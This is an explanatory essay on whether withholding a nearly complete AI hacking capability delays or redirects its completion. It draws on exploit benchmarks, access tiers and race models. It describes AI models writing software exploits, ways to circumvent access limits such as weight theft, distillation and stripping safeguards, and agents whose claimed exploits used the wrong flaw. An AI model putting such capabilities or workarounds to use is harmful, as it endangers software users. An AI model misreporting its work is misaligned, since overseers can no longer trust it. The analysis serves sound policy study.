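# How restricting access to a nearly complete dangerous AI capability affects who finishes it

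## What the final step is and how restriction can change who takes it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models decide who may use them, and some have withheld models because they feared what outsiders would do with them. The decision is difficult when a model is nearly dangerous, meaning that one more piece of work would make it capable of serious harm. Withholding the model may stop others from ever doing that work, but it may also only delay them or leave the work to someone less careful than the company.

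Computer security offers a well-measured example. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills an attacker needs. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in a program. Exploit development means working out how to use that weakness, for instance by finding the exact input that makes the program run the attacker's code. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a model, Claude Opus 4.6, that was good at discovery but poor at exploit development. It had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers had it try to turn those flaws into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they reran the experiment with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, it produced working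 exploits 181 times.

Those are a company's figures about its own products, but the same order appears elsewhere, with models able to find vulnerabilities before they could exploit them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports the security firm Forescout's tests of 50 models from many sources. In the 2025 tests, 55% of models failed basic vulnerability research and 93% failed at exploit development. In 2026 every model could do the research tasks, and half could write a working exploit unaided.

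### Where the final step lies

Opus 4.6 was a *near-complete capability*, meaning a technology that is one identifiable piece of work away from a stated dangerous ability. The remaining piece of work is the *final step*. Whether a model is near-complete depends on which ability is stated, because a model can be complete for one purpose and several steps short for another.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) treats exploitation as a ladder of 16 capabilities. On the lowest rungs a model reaches the flawed code, and a little higher it makes the program crash. Further up it can read and alter memory that should be off limits, first inside the program's sandbox and then outside it. At the top it runs code of its own choosing. Lee and Brumley gave each model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, together with the patches that fixed them. In May 2026 the eight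 publicly available models routinely caused crashes, but only one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got past the sandbox, and on a single flaw. Mythos Preview reached the top rung on 18 of the 41. Which step counts as final therefore depends on the harm in question. The public models could already cause crashes but were several rungs short of letting attackers take over browsers.

The final step is often further training. Mythos Preview learned to write exploits without Anthropic setting out to teach it; Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Gains of that kind require a new frontier model, which few organisations can build. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a particular task, costs far less. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) put its usual cost at under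 1% of the original training cost and concluded that a wide range of actors could improve frontier models in such ways.

The missing piece can also be a tool. A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that lets it run commands, divides up the job and feeds results back. GPT-5.5 reached the top of Lee and Brumley's ladder on only one flaw, and only when it ran in OpenAI's own command-line harness. In Lee and Brumley's plain harness, it stopped just short. The security company Semgrep found a broader effect when it tested how well models detect one common type of access-control flaw. No Claude model scored above 37% in Anthropic's standard coding tool, while Opus 4.8 scored 53% in a harness Semgrep built for the purpose. Semgrep's co-founder told SC Media that the harness mattered more than the choice of model. That result came from one run on one dataset, and it covered only detection.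 Lee and Brumley found a smaller effect for exploits against a hardened target. Coaching and better handling of long sessions saved time and money, but the lack of them did not seem to be what held models back.

In other cases, the missing piece is equipment. A government may have a workable bomb design but lack the enrichment plant to make the fuel, and an AI developer may know how to train a model but lack the chips.

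Turning an exploit into an attack also takes operational skill. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that someone still has to find targets, deliver the exploit to them and escape detection. Even a working exploit may need to be adapted for each victim. In *php2shell*, the security firm Hacktron gave five models a working exploit for PHP, the language behind a large share of websites, and asked them to adapt it to one particular server. Two restricted-lineage models from Anthropic and OpenAI succeeded, one in about three and a half hours and the other in about six. Three models with downloadable parameters failed, one of them after more than 20 hours. This is one vendor's test of one exploit, but public records also suggest that something beyond exploit-writing holds attackers back. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined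 a decade of such records and found that disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, while the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed.

A nearly complete capability does not stay that way for long. In mid-October 2026 OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the agents listed 2,308 suspected bugs, reproduced 1,724 and produced exploits for 948 distinct flaws. Each exploit gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. The average cost was $1,279. Later that month Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* recorded a similar price, roughly $1,000 per exploit, for GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. GLM 5.3 worked from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had published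 but not yet shipped to users, and these fixes pointed to each flaw. The same model had failed Hacktron's test after 20 hours of work. By the end of October, people with an open model could already write an exploit from a published fix, so their final step was perhaps adapting the exploit to a live target.

### Who gets access, and who holds off

*Restriction* means any measure that keeps some actors from using a technology or learning how it works. The strictest form is *secrecy*, under which only the developer's staff can use the model. A developer can relax this by giving access to *selected partners*, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Under *hosted access*, a wider public can use the model, but it stays on the provider's computers, where the provider can monitor how people use it and cut them off. With *open weights*, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that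 training produced, for anyone to download. This release cannot be undone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that users can then remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines that nobody monitors.

Outsiders can also get around hosted access. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, mentions theft of the weights, access bought through intermediaries, and distillation, in which an outsider trains a model on the hosted model's answers. Developers also move from one form of access to another. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai, which let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 for two weeks and then released the weights, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of exploitation. A restriction may also cover only knowledge. OpenAI's Linux exploits included ten techniques that were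 new to the outside kernel experts it consulted, and its published account leaves out the details.

A developer is *refraining* when it chooses not to take the final step itself. This is a separate decision from restricting access, though the two are easy to confuse because withholding a model also looks like holding back. OpenAI restricted without refraining when it built 948 exploits and then withheld its techniques. A company could also refrain without restricting, by publishing the weights of a bug-finding model and never training it to attack anything.

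A developer can most easily refrain from the final step when it is a separate project. For example, a developer that does not want an attack harness can decline to build one. But if Carlini and colleagues are right about where Mythos Preview's skill came from, a developer that wanted to avoid it would have had to forgo general improvements in coding and reasoning, which few commercial developers would do, or train the skill away afterwards.

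An actor excluded by a restriction can look for an *adequate substitute*, Commey's term for another route to the same capability that is good enough for the intended use. A model may be an adequate substitute for finding flaws but useless for breaking into a network. An excluded actor's *substitution rate* is its chance per unit of time of obtaining an adequate substitute. Exclusion may raise that rate by giving the actor a reason to put more work into its own version, and this extra work is called *induced effort*.

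### Four outcomes and a worked example

Restriction can change whether and when anyone takes the final step. It can also change whether the *leader* (the actor closest to finishing) or a *laggard* (an actor somewhere behind) takes it first, and how carefully that actor does so. In the Linux project, for example, OpenAI's staff checked an early batch of 200 claimed exploits and found that 20 had used a different flaw from the one assigned, so OpenAI added an independent check. Its researchers review every exploit and patch before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers. A criminal group with the same agents could skip the review and send nothing to the maintainers.

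These outcomes can move in opposite directions. Suppose, for example, that two developers could take the final step, a careful one that finishes at a rate of *a* per year and a careless one that finishes at a rate of *b*. A rate is the chance of finishing per unit of time for a developer that has not finished yet. At a rate of 0.8 per year, the chance of finishing is about 0.2% on any given day and 55% over a whole year. The yearly chance is less than 80% because the developer can finish only once.

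If the rates stay constant and the two work independently, the chance that the careful developer is still unfinished after *T* years is exp(−*aT*), and for the careless one it is exp(−*bT*). Multiplying them gives the chance that neither has finished. The chance that somebody has is therefore

1 − exp(−(*a* + *b*)*T*).

At every moment the odds that the next to finish is the careless developer are *b* to *a*, so the chance that the careless one is first is

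*b* / (*a* + *b*).

The table applies both formulas to four made-up situations over one year. It also gives the average wait until someone finishes, which is 1/(*a* + *b*).

| Situation | *a* | *b* | Careless developer is first | Someone finishes within a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 33% | 70% | 10 months |
| Restriction halves *b* | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20% | 63% | 12 months |
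| Restriction provokes effort | 0.8 | 0.6 | 43% | 75% | 9 months |
| Restriction, and the careful developer refrains | 0 | 0.2 | 100% | 18% | 5 years |

If restriction works as intended and halves the careless developer's rate, that developer's chance of finishing first falls from one in three to one in five. The chance that anyone finishes barely changes, because the careful developer already accounted for most of the combined speed. If induced effort outweighs the obstacle and *b* rises to 0.6, restriction does worse than sharing in every column. Even with only two developers and two known rates, whether restriction works depends on the goal. Someone who wants a careful developer to be first and someone who wants no one to finish this year can rightly disagree about whether the same restriction was worthwhile.

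The last row is the hardest to judge because refraining cuts the chance of completion within the year from 63% to 18%, by far the largest drop in the table, but also ensures that whoever does finish is careless. The second effect is less bad than it sounds, because a careless developer working at a rate of 0.2 has an 18% chance of finishing within the year whether or not the careful one is competing. Refraining removes the chance that the careful developer finishes first, which raises the chance that the careless one finishes first within the year from 13% to 18%.

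Whether those five points matter depends on what the careful developer could achieve by finishing first. If it would use its lead to get flaws patched before anyone could exploit them, refraining gives up real protection. Refraining looks much better if completion is dangerous no matter who does it, because the capability could be stolen or cause an accident. On these numbers, and counting only the harm done by whoever finishes first, refraining is better if a careful completion does more than about a ninth of the harm of a careless one.

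The formulas also imply that someone eventually finishes as long as either rate stays above zero. Even in the last row, the chance reaches 86% after ten years. Under these assumptions, restriction only delays completion. It prevents completion in a useful sense only if the rates later fall to zero or the danger passes first, for example because the vulnerable software is no longer used.

Real rates are neither constant nor independent. A theft or a published method can speed up everyone at once. A developer shut out by a restriction usually has to find an adequate substitute before it can start on the final step, and as Commey notes, successive stages do not combine into a constant rate of completion. Completion is unlikely at first and becomes more likely later, which a single number *b* cannot represent. Using *b* also assumes that each developer's level of care is fixed, but a careful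 developer may start dropping checks if it hears that a rival is close behind.

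## The arguments for withholding and for sharing

People who would withhold a nearly complete capability and people who would share it mostly want the same things. Both want the final step to be taken late or by someone careful. They disagree about how outsiders behave when a developer denies them access, and about how defenders use the time before the capability is complete.

### The case for withholding

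The case for a developer keeping a nearly complete capability from others, at least for now, rests mainly on four claims. The more actors who could take the final step, the more likely one of them will. Delay gives defenders time to prepare. A developer can release a model later but cannot take back published weights. Sharing also shortens the leader's lead, and a leader without a lead has no time to be careful.

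Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) make the claim about numbers precise in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine several people who could each do something that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has to guess whether publishing would do good. If publishing would do harm, it still happens as soon as one person wrongly thinks it would do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

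If each of *N* people goes ahead with probability *p*, and they judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each person has a 5% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five people and 64% with twenty. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, the individual chance, *p*, depends on how large people's errors tend to be. Each person's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a person wrongly judges the action to be beneficial whenever the error is larger than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. With four such people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%.

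None of the actors in this model intends harm. But a criminal group that wants the harmful result has a *p* close to 1, so one such group among the capable actors matters more than a dozen well-meaning ones.

On this formula, shutting out 15 of 20 capable actors cuts the risk from 64% to 23%, but that gain can disappear over time. If 5% is each actor's chance per year, five actors pose the same 64% risk over four years that 20 pose in one. The gain would also disappear if the restriction made the remaining five more willing to go ahead, raising *p* to 18.5% for each.

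The assumption that developers judge independently is also doubtful, because they read the same research and worry about the same rivals, so they are likely to be wrong together. In the extreme case where all twenty would reach the same verdict, the risk is 5% however many there are. Bostrom and colleagues give an example of how a shared fear can change people's minds. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he confided in colleagues, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

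Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this position should be slower to act alone, though they admit that history does not clearly support this, since many people who defied their contemporaries turned out to be right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on that admission. The reply is relevant here because one developer can also decide alone to withhold. When a project needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic party decides, and Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. The only company with a capability has this kind of veto over sharing it.

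Early in OpenAI's history, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that the company should become less open as it got closer to its goal. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduces, he supposed that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one and that AI could improve very suddenly. Publishing everything would then make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. His argument depends on there being an actor who has the hardware but lacks the science, because publication would not help an actor who had both or neither.

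Restricting outsiders' access still leaves the capability available to the developer's own staff and systems. Lawfare criticises rules that focus on deployment because some of the most serious future risks might come from how companies use models internally.

Delay helps only if defenders can use it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would spread a technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They would restrict capabilities for engineering diseases, because a virus can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure. They would also restrict capabilities for attacking power and water systems, whose operators may leave flaws unpatched for years. Some of those systems cannot stop running long enough for repairs, and others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business.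 Flaws can be fixed sooner in software that gets frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser.

This weakens the argument that delay will help defenders. A water company that takes ten years to patch its systems gains little from a six-month head start. A browser maker could do a lot in six months, but Hendrycks and colleagues are least worried about browsers. A short delay is therefore most useful for software that is quick to repair, and a restriction would have to last for years to do much good where repairs are slow.

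Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are also pessimistic about defence because some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to make than to counter. They do not think it is enough for companies to withhold models, and want governments to build the means to halt frontier AI development everywhere, so that all developers stop together. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep a voluntary agreement of this kind, since armed forces want these capabilities and nobody has a reliable way to check who is cheating.

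Withholding is also easier to reverse than release. A developer that waits loses the benefits of release in the meantime, but it can still publish the weights later, whereas it cannot recall them once they are published. That is a reason to wait even for a developer that thinks release would probably do good. However, being able to decide later matters little if another company publishes a similar model next month. Waiting can also do permanent damage, for instance if attackers break into a hospital that could have protected itself with the withheld model.

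Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness shrinks the leading developer's lead by giving everyone the same algorithms, which leaves less time for safety work. Suppose a developer can build the controls for an advanced AI only once the rest of the system works, and building them takes another six months. A developer with a year's lead can stop to do this, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken, perhaps by a team that skips the controls. A large lead also lets a developer accept safeguards that make its system slower. The argument fails if the leader would spend its lead on something other than safety, or if the leader is less careful than the developers behind it.

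### The case for sharing

The case for sharing starts with the people a restriction shuts out. Determined actors will find another route to the capability, and exclusion gives them a reason to build their own version, which the original developer cannot monitor. Defenders with little money go without the capability. If rivals expected a share of the benefits, they would have less reason to hurry, and if developers published what their models can do, dangerous abilities would be less of a surprise. A developer should therefore share what it has, or at least show that withholding it does some good.

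People who claim that outsiders will manage anyway usually argue in terms of *marginal risk*, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to open models in 2024. A criminal's use of an open model to write an exploit is weak evidence of marginal risk, because the criminal might have written the exploit as easily without the model. The comparison should also include tools that will soon exist, so marginal risk depends heavily on the substitution rate. Releasing a model today adds six months of danger if criminals would otherwise get an equivalent in six months, and five years of danger if they would otherwise wait that long.

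The test can mislead when many developers apply it in turn. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little while the total risk keeps growing. The test can also understate the risk of a near-complete model, which may add almost nothing until someone supplies the missing piece.

Whether substitutes keep appearing depends on what outsiders lack. If they need something that stays hard to get, determination alone will not be enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* observes that nuclear controls have been enforceable, at enormous cost, because bombs need enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. Hendrycks and colleagues think advanced chips can be a similar bottleneck for AI, since only a few companies can make them and more computing power reliably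 produces better models. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, expect controlling the spread of AI to become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

The argument that exclusion provokes rivals draws on work about races between countries. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that a country should hurry to build AI that matches the best humans at every kind of thinking. It says a country that holds this view tries to speed up its own work and to slow its competitors. Withholding technology is one way to slow them. The paper objects that a country's own conduct affects whether its rivals race, so it should not treat a rival's programme as fixed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly argues that states would prefer mutual restraint and will race only if they believe others will.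 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and warns the United States against provoking it.

These works are about countries that fear domination, so a rival may react less strongly to losing access to one bug-finding model. But a government or company that relies on foreign models or chips has a reason to pay for an alternative once it sees that its supplier can cut it off. Being excluded can't make a rival work much harder if it is already working as hard as it can, and working harder achieves little if the rival lacks the people or equipment.

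Restricting access may hurt defenders more than attackers. An intelligence agency can train its own model or steal someone else's, but a volunteer who maintains free software probably can't do either. Bernardi and colleagues argue more generally that limiting the spread of AI hinders good uses as well as bad ones. Developers can reduce the damage by giving selected defenders access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This works well if a few large software makers do most of the repairs and send them to everyone automatically, but badly for an organisation that has to find and fix flaws in its own software.

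The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues much more broadly that the benefits of open AI platforms are "overwhelming", and he lists progress, safety, economic development and cultural diversity among them. He worries more about proprietary systems that control what people read than about misuse of open ones. Someone could agree with him about open models in general and still want to withhold one that writes exploits.

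Rivals might also slow down if they shared in the benefits. Bostrom argues that developers who expect to do well even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. But a rival could accept the benefits and keep racing, which is the main difficulty with any bargain that exchanges technology for restraint.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has defended the worry about sudden jumps. He argued in 2023 that sharing information about what language models can do reduces risk on balance, even though it attracts investment. In his view, if people underestimate the models they already have, unused ability builds up until someone exploits a lot of it at once. Publishing early spreads the change over a longer period and gives people practice in dealing with it.

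Arthur Kantrowitz made a related argument about rivalry between nations in 1989. As *Thoughts on the Weapon of Openness* summarises his essay, he thought the long-term drawbacks of secrecy outweighed its benefits, so open societies would end up with better technology. This favours openness for anyone who wants an open society to finish first, but faster progress is a reason against openness for anyone who wants nobody to finish.

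Christiano's argument is about information, so a developer can act on it without releasing a model. OpenAI did something similar when it published the number of Linux exploits its agents had built but left out the techniques. Rivals can learn from the number alone that the goal is within reach, and they may find that more useful than any technical detail. Publishing such results does net harm if it speeds up rivals more than it helps everyone else prepare.

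### Openness in the short run and the long run

Bostrom favours almost any increase in openness in the near term, because many people can use the same software or idea at little extra cost. He finds the effect on progress less clear over a few years, since companies may invest less in research if they cannot keep the profits. He thinks a single developer that chooses to be open probably speeds up progress, while a rule that forces openness on everyone could speed it up or slow it down.

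His main long-run worry is that openness about code and scientific ideas will shrink the leading developer's lead, because a close race makes it harder to stop and put controls in place. He thinks developers should share safety techniques at every stage, as long as this doesn't reveal too much else. Openness about what models can do has mixed effects, since it helps outsiders prepare but may also intensify the race.

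Bostrom also explains how openness affects who takes the final step. If every developer works in secret, each must make every discovery itself, so a large group's advantage is more than proportional to its size. If everyone shares the same knowledge and only one insight is missing, a group's chance of finding it is roughly proportional to its size. Suppose a company with 100 researchers is competing with ten groups of ten. If chances are proportional to size, one of the small groups wins half the time. If chances rise with the square of size, one of them wins only about 9% of the time. Sharing everything except the final step could therefore make a small group much more likely to take it.

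The effect is different if the missing piece is hardware. Once everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to those who can pay for computing power, mostly governments and large companies. Whether openness helps small actors or powerful ones therefore depends on what is missing.

A developer could get the benefits of both approaches by sharing its work early and withholding it later. Bostrom notes that ideas published long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so sharing them early may have little downside. Sutskever had much the same plan for OpenAI. But a developer who can stop sharing at any time has not really promised to share anything, so rivals have less reason to slow down.

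### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, takes a position between the two sides. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, but she thinks any attempt to indefinitely prevent such AI from spreading would fail and would require very intrusive surveillance.

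Her reason is that AI gets cheaper in a way that nuclear weapons have not. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. She says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip within a couple of years. Regulators who target the most advanced models can therefore concentrate on a few enormous projects, but those who target a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, have to cover more people and machines every year. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

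Toner therefore wants defenders to prepare during what she calls the *adaptation buffer*, the period before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. It begins when people can clearly see what attackers will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, governments could plan for recovery after a major attack and help infrastructure operators improve their security, while companies could build the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive software. For biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many diseases and stockpiling protective equipment. Many of these measures don't need AI, so defenders could start on them without access to the withheld model.

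Better forecasting and restriction can each lengthen the buffer. Suppose that in January testers can tell that models will soon write reliable exploits. A restricted model does so in June, and an open one matches it in December. Defenders who act on the January warning have eleven months to prepare, five more than those who wait until June. A restriction that delays the open model until March gives both groups three more months, so in this example better forecasting gains more time than restriction does. Toner supports both. She values the usual gap of months or years between private models and open equivalents, and she finds that many supporters of restriction want only a year or two of delay when she presses them.

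The buffer can be too short. Toner worries about very fast progress, about several threats arriving together, and about new techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Such techniques are especially dangerous when a model that anyone can download is nearly complete. If it lacks only a good harness, the buffer ends when someone publishes one, and restricting newer models does not help. Toner also limits her argument to misuse, and is much less confident that people could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

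### The assumptions in dispute

If a model is one easy step from causing harm, there is a strong reason to withhold it, but withholding achieves little if models that anyone can download are also one easy step away. The case for restriction is therefore strongest when the withheld model is a small step from causing harm and everything else is much further away.

The other assumptions affect one another too. If the step from public models is easier, more actors can take it and the substitution rate is higher, so defenders have less time. The table lists what each side expects and the evidence that could show which is right.

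| Assumption | Withholding is better if | Sharing is better if | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of capable actors | Few could finish, and restriction keeps it that way | Many could finish already | How many groups reach the capability without access to the withheld model |
| Size of the final step | It is small from the withheld model but large from public ones | It is small from public models too | What it costs outsiders to finish, starting from a public model |
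| Substitution rate | Excluded actors need years to find an adequate substitute | They need weeks or months | The time until the first adequate substitute appears |
| Induced effort | Rivals were already doing all they could, or extra effort gets them nowhere | Exclusion leads them to build a version they would not otherwise have built | Whether excluded actors increase their efforts more than similar actors who kept access |
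| Use made of the delay | Defenders repair what attackers would have exploited | Defenders do little, or cannot act without the withheld model | The share of known flaws that users have patched before the capability spreads |

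## Game-theoretic models of sharing and withholding in a race

A rival that loses access may work harder or give up, depending on what it stands to gain and what it knows. Several researchers have used game theory to work out when each is likely. They specify the players, their choices, what each player knows and how much it values each outcome. Then they usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. In most of these models the danger is an accident during development that harms everyone, so they are less informative about criminals who misuse a finished capability.

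### How rivals affect a developer's care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of care between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

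A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same care, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its care by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. It also loses *ε*/*n*, which is the extra chance of failure multiplied by its chance of winning. The gain and the loss are equal when

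*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

and if this comes to more than 1, teams take every precaution. Adding teams reduces care because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to pay for its own carelessness. What it gains by cutting a corner stays the same.

If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap between the top two matters. If the leader is 0.3 ahead, enmity is 0.5 and the leader's care is 0.6, the runner-up would have to lower its own care to 0.3 to draw level. That would give it a 30% chance of a working AI, for an expected value of 0.3. Letting the leader win has the same expected value, from a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would do better to overtake it. In general, the leader's care equals the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

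If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks because they would be unlikely to win otherwise, while strong teams can take precautions and still have a good chance of winning. A team with capability *x* chooses care of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1.

The table applies the resulting formulas to a race with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2. In this race, capability adds at most two points to a team's score, and dropping every precaution adds one.

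| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes disaster more likely in almost every case. It can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely, because the winner is then dangerous only if it is weak, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. If *μ* is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

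These results mostly favour restriction, which can keep the number of teams small and widen the leader's lead. But sharing could also help if it made rivals less hostile. Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the two-team risk from 42% to 23% when capabilities are public, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust by sharing discoveries or merging projects.

### Decisiveness and disclosure

The highest score always wins in that model, so a tiny lead is worth a lot of carelessness. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same choices and payoffs for two states but let luck play a part. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

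exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

Here *m* is the race's *decisiveness*, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 5 and 98% if *m* is 20.

Decisiveness tends to be low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 scientists knew enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to raise a competitor's chance of winning.

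Emery-Xu and colleagues compare what happens when capabilities are unknown, private and public. Learning a rival's capability can make a state more careful or less. If the two states turn out to be far apart in capability, the laggard cannot win by cutting corners on safety, so both can be careful. If they turn out to be close, both cut corners to get ahead. In the plotted case, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, and riskier above that. When states do not know even their own capability, they are always at least as safe as in the other two cases.

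How much harm disclosure does in a decisive race depends on how widely capabilities vary. In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' race with two teams, so their formulas apply. At the settings behind the plot (a *μ* of 1.44), the risk is 49% whether capabilities are public or private, and 20% if nobody knows anything, so disclosure does almost no harm. When capabilities vary more widely (a *μ* of 4), the risk is 21% if they are public and 8% if they are private. This is because the winner of a private race is reckless only if both states are weak, which is rare when capabilities vary widely, whereas in a public race the states only have to be close in capability.

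A race to take one known final step is likely to be decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues favour making knowledge of capabilities public in a field's early stages and keeping it private in the last ones. Their view supports Christiano's argument for publicising what models can do while a technology is young, but not when only one step remains.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War rivalries. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think honest disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, was a disclosure nobody could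 doubt, and it showed that the two countries were close. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. These few chosen cases illustrate the model but don't test it. The missile case is also an odd example of secrecy, since it began with a public claim that nobody could check.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap between competitors lowers the risk if they have little enmity but raises it if they are bitter rivals. If that model is right, a restriction that pushes a bitter rival further behind could make the race more dangerous.

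The models so far also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this too, by letting the loser's tests cause accidents. A careful state is then still exposed to its rival's mistakes, so its own care does less to protect it. When enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, each takes 45% less care if both states' tests matter equally than if only the winner's tests matter. This counts against a restriction that leads an excluded rival to build and test its own version.

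### When every company publishes

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies rather than between states. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going faster raises a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but gives safety researchers less time at each level of capability. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have, so each company bears only a third of the loss it risks by going faster.

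In Gan's main case, a company with a one-year lead over two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. The table shows how this changes when a lead matters more or less.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
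| They race, and a lead matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| They race, and a lead matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Only two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| All three follow the pace that is best for them jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers illustrate how the model behaves and are not estimates of real risks. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the value of a lead so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The direction of the effects is more informative than their size. Gan finds that decisiveness makes a race more dangerous, as Emery-Xu and colleagues did, and that having more competitors does too, as Armstrong and colleagues did.

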